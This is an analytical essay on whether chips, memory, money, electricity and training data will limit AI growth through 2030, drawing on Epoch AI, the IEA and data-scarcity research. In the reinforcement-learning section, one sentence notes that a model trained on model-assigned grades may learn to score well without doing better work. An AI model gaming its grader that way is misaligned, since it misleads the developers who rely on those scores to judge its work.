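Memory may be the hardest of these inputs to expand. It was one of the two bottlenecks in the 2024 study, and in May 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a finding that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. That increase is consistent with a shortage of an input that is hard to replace, but some of it must reflect greater quantity as well as higher prices. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips holds about 50% more memory than a rack of the GB200 chips that preceded it.

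Money has also become a constraint. Worldwide capital spending on AI, which pays for chips, buildings and other long-lived equipment, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output according to Epoch AI. Once the largest developers have taken most of the existing chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of what the world now produces. That is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Carey had said the same about continuing the old trend for more than a decade.

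Until recently, the companies with the largest data centres could pay for them out of their own earnings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, following an earlier projection as it rose. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

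Companies that spend more than they earn must borrow, sell shares or use up savings. They can do this for years, as long as investors believe AI will earn the money back. Investors had some reason to believe this in 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. A trend financed this way can break for reasons that an analysis of physical limits would miss, such as a year of disappointing sales.

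### Rents for chips

Rapid growth in use doesn't prove scarcity, as Simon insisted, but prices can help show it. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rental prices would normally fall, because new chips do more work per dollar and make the old ones less attractive.

The Colossus 1 deal also suggests a shortage of computing power. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second site. That is at most $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, ignoring the second site. OpenAI paid roughly $2 an hour in 2025, based on its average capacity that year and the $16 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing. The comparison is crude because nobody has published how much of the second site Anthropic gets.

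By Simon's standards, a few months of rising rents are weak evidence, since he expected shortages to raise prices for a while. For example, Lohn and Musser reported that graphics chips were selling for two or three times their retail price during the 2021 shortage, and warned that computation might get more expensive as demand outran supply. Prices fell in 2022, partly because more chips reached the market and partly because cryptocurrency miners stopped buying them, but demand for AI may not collapse in the same way.

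### Can chips keep up with demand for tokens?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure the shortage directly by comparing the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people want. It assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of world capacity, run Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download.

The chips handle a request in two stages. They first process the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by how fast they can calculate. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored data about the text so far, so this stage is limited by how fast the memory can supply data. Epoch AI calculated the time for each stage and corrected the results against 111 measured runs of a similar model, because real chips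 fall well short of their advertised speeds.

Whether the chips could meet demand depended heavily on the length of the prompts. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, typical of a model working through a large software project by itself, they could generate only 500 million. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips had several times the capacity needed for short prompts, but possibly far too little for long ones.

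Epoch AI estimates that capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand is growing about tenfold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

The demand figure is the weaker of the two. The top of the range assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as some engineers at Apple, who may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. The growth rate comes from about one year of data on tokens processed by Google and other companies, and some of those tokens came from small, cheap models. The tenfold growth is also in demand at current prices. If demand exceeds supply, prices will rise until some buyers give up or switch to smaller models.

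### The price of a token and the price of a task

AI has become much cheaper when measured by the work customers want from it. One way to measure this is to pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it each year. According to Epoch AI, that price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Even a 9-fold annual drop is far faster than the fall in solar prices. This measure is close to how Simon wanted to measure scarcity, by the price of light instead of the price of whale oil.

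But the amount of work per token varies. A task's price is the price per token times the number of tokens it takes, and newer models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold and a task takes twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Tokens also differ in how much chip time they take. In the estimates above, the same chips generate 40 times fewer tokens per second when prompts are long, so a token at the end of a long task uses about 40 times as much chip time as one in a short conversation.

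Whether tasks have become cheaper depends on whether the buyer needs a fixed quality or always wants the best model. A summary of the same quality as two years ago now costs much less, because a small model can write it. Someone who always buys the best available model gets better work but may pay more for each job. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to widen this gap, with the best models rising in price while most people move to smaller ones that soon match today's best. Computation would then keep getting more plentiful for buyers who need a fixed quality, but scarcer for those who always want the best model.

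### Getting more from each chip

High prices should also lead people to economise, and AI companies have many ways to do so. While a chip waits for the data it needs from memory to continue one answer, it can process the next customer's prompt. A small model can predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this technique alone raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Developers have also found ways to compress the data that a model stores about earlier text, so that it fetches less from memory.

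These savings now appear in worldwide figures. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity was therefore producing almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. The response was large and fast, and it helped most with the long tasks for which chips were scarcest.

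Buyers have also found substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the AI computing capacity the world had bought by the end of 2025. However, TPUs also need high-bandwidth memory, so they relieve a shortage of Nvidia processors but not a shortage of memory.

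Growth of 4.6-fold is still less than half the tenfold growth in demand for tokens, and greater efficiency may raise demand further. When a task gets cheaper, people find uses for it that weren't worth paying for before. In 1865, Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. An AI company that halves the cost of an answer may likewise need more chips.

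## Will electricity supply limit AI?

Since the 1990s, forecasters have predicted that computing would outgrow the power supply. They have mostly been wrong because computing became more efficient, but such gains may not help AI as much.

### The internet and coal

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills told readers of *Forbes* to "dig more coal". They estimated that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They expected the digital economy to use half of the country's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprinted the article along with the two men's long argument about it. Lovins, who promoted energy efficiency professionally, pointed out that a coal-industry group had sponsored part of Mills's research.

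Huber and Mills multiplied the number of devices by the power they assumed each one used. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories used 1,000 watts and that the owner was online for 12 hours a week. That comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, but their estimate was about 1,000.

Jonathan Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used measurements instead. Berkeley Lab (2001) reported that a PC with a 17-inch monitor drew 135 watts. Correcting Mills's assumptions about this and similar equipment cut his estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. The group calculated that office and network equipment used 74 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, which was 2% of American electricity. Including telephone switches and the manufacture of chips and computers raised the total to about 3%.

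The forecast was further off than the estimate. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), data centres now use about 5% of American electricity. Home computers and phones add to that, but the total is still far below half.

Huber and Mills knew that chips were getting more efficient, but they thought demand was growing faster, as people now say about AI. Lovins replied that manufacturers had strong reasons to save power, since it cost money and too much would melt the chips.

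### Andrae and Edler's scenarios

In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Andrae and Edler, of the Chinese technology company Huawei, projected the electricity use of data centres to 2030. They started from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2010. For each later year, they multiplied the previous year's use by the growth in data traffic, then reduced it by an assumed gain in efficiency. Their formula gives these results:

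| Scenario | Traffic in 2030 compared with 2010 | Yearly efficiency gain until 2021 | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 57 times | 15% | 1,140 TWh |
| Expected | 76 times | 10% | 2,970 TWh |
| Worst | 111 times | 5% | 7,900 TWh |

Andrae and Edler assumed an efficiency gain of only 5% a year from 2022 in every scenario. In the worst scenario, data centres use 13% of the world's electricity and communication technology as a whole uses 51%. Andrae and Edler doubted this would happen, because of the cost, and expected an outcome between the best and middle scenarios. Other people quoted the high figures without mentioning these doubts. According to DatacenterDynamics, Andrae has since lowered his predictions, but the old figures still circulate.

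The IEA now expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030. That is less than in even Andrae and Edler's best-case scenario, although their projections did not include the AI boom.

Their method assumes that electricity use rises in proportion to traffic, apart from a steady efficiency gain. In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton calls it a common error to project from past energy use per unit of data. The power draw of network equipment depends on the number and speed of its ports, so carrying twice the data doesn't take twice the electricity.

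### The quiet years

Data centres did far more work in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, summarises the evidence, which he had just published with Eric Masanet and others in *Science*. Electricity use rose from 194 to 205 TWh, while the number of compute instances (virtual computers running on physical machines) rose 6.5-fold. The number of instances therefore grew by about 26% a year, while the energy used per instance fell by about 20% a year.

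Part of the saving came from chips that did more calculations with the same energy. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (*Science*, 2020) also attributes some of it to running more work on each server. An idle server still draws a good deal of power, so running many virtual computers on one busy machine takes much less electricity than running each on its own mostly idle machine.

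Data centres also wasted less energy on cooling and other overheads. Engineers measure this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Much of the improvement came when banks, shops and insurers closed their own inefficient server rooms and rented space from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, according to Data Center Knowledge.

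Of these savings, only the improvement in chips can continue for long. A bank that closes its server room and moves to a larger data centre makes that saving only once. PUE can't fall below 1, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak value of about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, so eliminating all of their overhead would save only about a sixth of their electricity. AI had less to gain from these other savings to begin with, because developers put most of their chips straight into large, modern data centres and kept them in heavy use.

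### How fast electricity use is growing now

Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. This was 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, to 155 TWh. Use by other data centres therefore grew by only about 6%, so the slow growth of earlier years has partly continued outside AI.

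These figures are uncertain. The research firm S&P Global puts the 2025 total about 60% higher. Our World in Data attributes almost two thirds of that gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out.

Power capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the maximum rate at which a facility can use energy. A facility that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly what New York State draws at its peak. They used less energy that year than a constant draw of 30 GW would have, because builders added much of the capacity during the year and data centres don't always run at full power.

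Epoch AI also estimates that AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year. If computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, the power it needs grows by g/1.4. Electricity use therefore stays constant only if capacity grows by no more than 40% a year. Starting from 30 GW, different growth rates give these results:

| Yearly growth in computing capacity | Yearly growth in power | Power doubles every | Power at the end of 2030 |
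|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | None | – | 30 GW |
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 23 months | 180 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 540 GW |
| 3.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 10 months | 2,200 GW |

Chip sales have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If capacity grows that fast until 2030, AI will need 540 GW, about 15% of the electricity the world generated in 2025.

The largest sites have grown faster than that. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months, so efficiency must have improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% estimate.

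The power capacity of the largest AI data center may not keep doubling every ten months. In November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, but continuing the trend would require about 3,600.

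### Projections to 2030

The IEA expects much slower growth. In April 2026 it projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it had raised this to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), with AI-focused sites accounting for about three quarters of the growth in use from 2025 to 2030. Those sites would then draw about 62 GW on average, about a ninth of the 540 GW that the current trend gives. Their electricity use would grow by 28% a year, compared with 50% in 2025.

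For years the agency wrongly projected that solar construction would level off, so its forecasts of a slowdown deserve some suspicion. But this time it got 2025 about right, and it gives specific reasons for slower growth, including delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

Even so, the IEA's figure of 62 GW looks low. The IEA tracks 93 AI data centres, which are only some of the world's AI sites. Their capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. Epoch AI has found that developers can go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years, so they have time to start and finish many more before 2030. Actual capacity will probably be well above the IEA's figure but well below what the trend predicts.

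Forecasts for the United States also vary widely. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use 325–580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and that their power needs have been doubling every year. If the United States had half of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, yearly doubling would take it past 100 GW in 2028, so his figure implies slower growth.

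### What is in short supply

The world has enough fuel to generate the electricity AI needs, but there aren't enough grid connections, transformers and gas turbines to supply data centres on time. The IEA found no general link between AI and energy companies' share prices, because AI is too small a customer, but it found a stronger link for makers of turbines and electrical equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a surge like that leads to long waits because factories take time to expand.

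Even where power stations have electricity to spare, local lines and substations may be unable to carry it to a new customer. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record queues for grid connections. In northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers plan far more data-centre capacity than the grid can supply at its peak. The IEA expects they won't build all of it.

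Data centres also cluster, so their small share of global electricity use is a misleading guide to local demand. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

Local opposition adds to the delays. Residents object to the noise, the pollution and the possible effect on their bills, and officials can withhold permits. Paying more for electricity can't remove a limit like the August 2026 pause on data-centre approvals in Texas.

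Money is less of an obstacle, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity and 30 GW to power it, or about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the 15–20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Americans typically pay, the electricity for one H100-equivalent costs 23–30 cents an hour. OpenAI was paying roughly $2 an hour for that much computing capacity. Even if the price of electricity doubled, the hourly cost would rise by no more than about 15%. AI companies can therefore outbid almost anyone for power, and they lose money every day that the chips they have bought sit idle without it.

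### Ways around the grid

Many developers are building gas-fired power stations beside their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection. xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days this way. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its projected increase in electricity use for all data centres equals about 59 GW of average demand, so on-site gas could supply between a quarter and almost half of the increase.

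A data centre that generates its own power can't shut down whenever a turbine needs repair, so developers have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than they use, which adds to the shortage of turbines. Only about a fifth of such projects in America have started clearing land or building.

The IEA also expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. AI chips often work in step, so a site's computing load can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. Batteries smooth out these swings and can store solar power for the evening. Most run down within hours, so they are little help in a cloudy week.

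The cheapest way to get more power may be to use the existing grid better. Engineers build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, the American grid could take on another 76 GW of demand if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% by using less power during those peaks. That reduction equals about 22 hours at full power. An AI company would lose far more by waiting a year for a grid connection than by making these cuts.

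Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already use power flexibly if it were easy. Stopping part of a large training run without wasting work is a difficult technical problem. Developers also have little reason to solve it unless the grid operator connects flexible customers sooner, as the IEA recommends.

If no single place can supply enough power, developers can split a training run across several. Training a leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power station can produce about 7 GW. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

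These options make it unlikely that electricity will stop AI's growth before 2030. Limited supply will delay some data centres and move others to places with spare power. But it could stop AI's growth later if the 2.5-fold growth continued, because by the end of 2032 AI would need about half of the electricity the world generates today.

### The Jevons effect

More efficient chips may not reduce AI's electricity use, because people may respond by running more tasks. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after Jevons's observation about steam engines. If each task takes a tenth of the energy it used to, total energy use falls by half when people ask for five times as many tasks, but doubles when they ask for twenty times as many.

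The figures for AI fit the second case. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, that increase would have required at least 15 times as many tasks as in 2024.

The mix of AI requests has shifted from simple questions toward agents, which use more electricity. A simple chatbot question takes about 0.3 watt-hours, while a request to an agent that reasons at length takes around 50, or about 170 times as much, according to estimates that Our World in Data collected. Mytton (2026) explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an agent splits a problem into many steps and calls the model for each one without waiting for a person to ask.

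This pattern doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models got much better as they got cheaper, and millions of people tried them for the first time, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Between 2010 and 2018, the energy data centres used per compute instance fell by 84%. Greater use slightly more than offset that saving, so their total electricity use rose by only 6%.

Cheaper electricity alone can't explain much of AI's growth, since electricity is a small part of AI's cost. Better chips matter more because they provide more computation per dollar.

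More efficient chips can lead to more computation rather than lower electricity use. This is clearest where power supply is the limiting factor. A company with a one-gigawatt connection will normally use all of it, so if its next chips are 40% more efficient, it gets 40% more computation from the same amount of electricity.

AI could also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA estimates that known applications, such as better control of factories and buildings, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 (about 3% of the world's final energy use) if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. But if AI makes the economy grow faster, it could raise energy demand by 1–4%, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

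### Do the conditions for adaptation hold?

Having substitutes is the easiest of the five conditions for adaptation to meet, since gas, solar, batteries and flexible demand can all replace a larger grid connection. Speed is a bigger problem, because a developer can build a data centre in under two years, while transmission lines often take much longer.

Prices only partly restrain demand for electricity and grid connections. AI companies pay for their electricity, but not for all the harm caused by generating it. xAI ran its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis on gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. A place in the queue for a grid connection can also be cheap compared with the value of a data centre,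 which encourages developers to apply in several places when they plan to build only one.

Other customers may pay too, although the evidence is mixed. A new data centre can lower their bills if the grid has spare capacity, because the utility spreads the same fixed costs over more sales. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, summarised by Ostrovsky, found that American states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower average prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

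These results mostly cover a period with spare capacity. In early 2026, wholesale electricity prices across several mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Household bills rise by less because they also cover delivery.

Some industry observers blame rising electricity prices more on the grid operator's forecasts than on the data centres themselves. Texas also has many new data centres, but forecasts affect prices less there, and its prices rose only about as much as the national average. If these observers are right, families in other states are already paying more for electricity because of forecasts that extrapolate demand.

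If a forecast overestimates how much electricity data centres will need, the mistake is slow to correct. Power lines and power stations last for decades, and somebody has to pay for them even if the data centres are never built. When utilities wait to build new equipment until AI companies commit to paying for it, those companies' shareholders bear that risk. Otherwise the utilities' other customers bear it, including people who have never used AI.

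## Did AI developers run out of training data?

AI developers need text to train on as well as chips and electricity, and the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than training runs do. The best-known forecast of a shortage, from 2022, was that developers would use up the good text by about 2024. Around then, developers did pass the forecast's estimate of the total supply, and they later used much more.

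### Counting the world's text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made separate estimates for all text and for good text. Their five methods for all text gave estimates from about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, a factor of a thousand. One method multiplied the number of internet users by the 10,000 to 100,000 words they assumed each user writes in a year. Others started from recorded speech or the number of web pages.

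Good text meant text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. Up to 170 million scientific papers, at 6,000 words each, make about a trillion words. Digitised books add 0.6–1.8 trillion and public computer code 0.3–4.2 trillion. These sources made up 30–50% of the text in the training sets of the time, and filtered web pages made up most of the rest. Villalobos and colleagues used that share to scale up the total and got about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

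They projected demand in two ways. One extended the growth of training sets, which had doubled about every 16 months. The other worked from forecasts of training compute, using a finding that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022: for a given amount of compute, a model learns most from about 20 tokens per parameter. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

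D = √(rC/6)

where D is the number of tokens, C is the training compute and r is the number of tokens per parameter. Four times the compute calls for only twice the text.

Both methods gave a median date in 2024 for running out of good text, although the paper's abstract used the more cautious wording "likely before 2026". The supply of good text grew by only 4–5% a year, too slowly to delay that date much.

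### What moved the date

Two years later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised the estimate of the usable stock to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper gave an 80% chance that developers would use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

The earlier estimate was based on a fixed mix of sources, so the supply of books and papers limited how much web text was worth adding. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than the curated sources did, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The 2022 paper had listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources as one reason its estimate could be wrong.

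A thirtyfold increase in the stock postponed the expected date by only about four years, from 2024 to 2028, because demand was growing so fast. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that training sets were growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they grow thirtyfold in 3.7 years. Private messages and closed social media platforms could raise the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the date by only another year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use much of this data, because of privacy law and because rival companies hold it.

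### Smaller and larger models

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This is called overtraining. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3-70B on about 210 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the recommended number.

By the formula above, overtraining by a factor of 5 takes 2.2 times as much text for the same compute, and overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text needed doubles every year, so the stock runs out about one year sooner with fivefold overtraining and more than three years sooner with hundredfold overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues get similar results, with the stock fully used in 2027 and 2025, respectively, instead of 2028.

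A developer short of text can do the opposite and train a larger model on the text it has. DeepMind's formula for a model's error shows how far this can go:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Enlarging the model shrinks the middle term towards zero, but with a fixed amount of text the last term stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models trained on 300 trillion tokens could improve them as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would if text were plentiful. After that, the gains from enlarging models level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

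This may be optimistic. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes repeatedly on small amounts of text and found that a shortage hurt larger models more, whereas the formula predicts the same penalty at every size. But their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models.

### Using text more than once

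In a simple model of reuse, each pass through the text is worth a fixed fraction δ of the pass before. Training k times on n tokens is then worth

n(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ)

fresh tokens. If δ is 0.9, four passes are worth 3.4 times the original text, sixteen passes are worth 8.1 times, and no number of passes is worth more than ten times. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post about limits to AI training, summarises experiments from 2023 in which about five passes were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and up to fifteen still helped somewhat.

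Real models can do worse than the formula predicts. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the error rises again after too many repetitions, because the model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

Developers can discourage memorising with weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay removes about 70% of the damage from overfitting. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that models also learn more from repeated text when many of their connections are kept at zero. Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with hiding random words from the model during some of its training. Hiding the words helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, a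 gain of that size postpones a shortage by less than four months, so developers would have to keep finding such improvements to make up for a fixed stock of text.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can also write training text for other models. Some of the best evidence that this helps comes from Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a test during its development, Moonshot trained one version ten times on the same factual text and another once on each of ten model-written rewordings, which contained no new facts. The first version answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the second about 29%.

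Models trained on the output of earlier models can also degrade over successive generations, a problem called model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it or pass it on. As this repeats, rare facts disappear, common ones take up more of the text, and errors accumulate.

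In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, told O'Brien the process was like photocopying a photocopy.

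But each generation in that experiment threw away the text it had learned from. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every training set, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then tested what happens if synthetic text is added to the human text instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the error of the first generation. With accumulation it is

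1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original error, which never exceeds 1.65. After 20 generations the error is 20 times as large in one case and 1.6 times as large in the other. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since the old web remains when new pages appear. It limits the harm from synthetic text but doesn't make that text useful. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that, in a related mathematical model, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the result. The effect therefore depends on the quality of the synthetic text and on how much human text remains in the mix. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that purely synthetic training sets still often do worse than mixtures containing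 some human text.

Developers act as if they believe both sets of results. Alibaba used earlier models to write part of the training text for its Qwen3 models. But DeepSeek removes mass-produced machine text from the web pages it collects, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the risk of model collapse as the reason. Developers can check the text they generate and keep the best, while machine text found on the web comes without such a check.

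### Buying text and hiring experts

For years developers mostly took text from the web without paying for it. By 2024 they were signing contracts with Reddit and news publishers, according to O'Brien, and DeepSeek now lists two sources for this stage of training, public data and licensed data. Unlike scraping, these contracts give some publishers a reason to keep producing text. But they add little to the total supply of text, since much of the licensed text was already on the web.

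At ten cents a word, paying people to write 33 trillion tokens of ordinary text, about what DeepSeek's largest recent model trained on, would cost $2.6 trillion. That is more than twice the world's yearly capital spending on AI. It makes more sense to buy small amounts of material that doesn't exist anywhere else. Forethought describes reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A finished spreadsheet on the web doesn't show how its author built it, so models can learn things from these demonstrations that they couldn't learn from more web text.

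Forethought also points out that this method stops working once a model matches the experts, because they can't demonstrate anything beyond their own ability. Better demonstrations then have to come from the model itself.

### Learning from checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For example, it might write 16 solutions to a maths problem with a known answer. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct solutions. The developer supplies the problems and a checker, and the model writes the rest of the training text. The method also works for computer code, which a program can check by running tests.

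Reinforcement learning can bring large gains. When DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero in early 2025, the share of problems the model solved from a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. According to Forethought, reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace of AI progress in 2025, when a lack of good web text would otherwise have slowed it. It is hard to test what would have happened otherwise, but the claim fits where developers have put their effort since.

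There is some doubt about how much new ability models gain from reinforcement learning. *Slowdown After 2028* describes experiments that compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when they had only a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 400 attempts, so training could raise its score a great deal just by making it more reliable at problems it could already solve.

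Reliability is valuable in itself, since users seldom want to sort through 400 answers. The experiments also used short training runs of 150 to 450 steps, so they are weak evidence about the much larger runs that followed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned to play better than any human without studying human games, which shows that reinforcement learning can create new ability.

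The rules of chess, however, determine who has won, while no program can check whether a business plan is sound or an essay is persuasive in the way it can check a sum. Developers can have a model grade such work against a list of criteria, but a model trained on those grades may learn to score well without doing better work. How much this limit matters depends on whether skill at maths and code carries over to other work. As of September 2026, Forethought believed that this transfer was still fairly limited and that developers might need to build separate practice tasks for most parts of a complicated job.

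### Is the shortage only postponed?

The case that training data is running short rests partly on a change in how developers build models. Many leading models are now sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. Sparse models learn more from the same compute, but they need more text. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the best number of training tokens per active parameter is about three times as high as for an ordinary model when one parameter in eight is active, and six times as high when one in 32 is.

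Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter to be best for an ordinary model, Llama 3, so the post arrives at 120 and 240 for the two sparse designs. With these numbers, the formula for D gives the following needs, in trillions of tokens:

| Training compute (FLOP) | All parameters active | 1 in 8 active | 1 in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (about the size of Grok 4's run) | 58 | 100 | 140 |
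| 4 × 10^27 | 160 | 280 | 400 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 580 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 × 10^29 (the trend for about 2030) | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

The post expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to be possible in 2026. Training a very sparse model with that much compute would require more than the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable, a figure that includes repeated use of the same data. By 2030, training would require nine times that stock.

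These amounts would make the best use of the compute, but a developer can use less data. It could make its models less sparse, though they would then learn less from each operation, or it could spend the compute on reinforcement learning or video instead. These are substitutes of the kind Simon described, and as usual they may be worse. The table also assumes that ratios measured on much smaller runs still hold for the largest ones.

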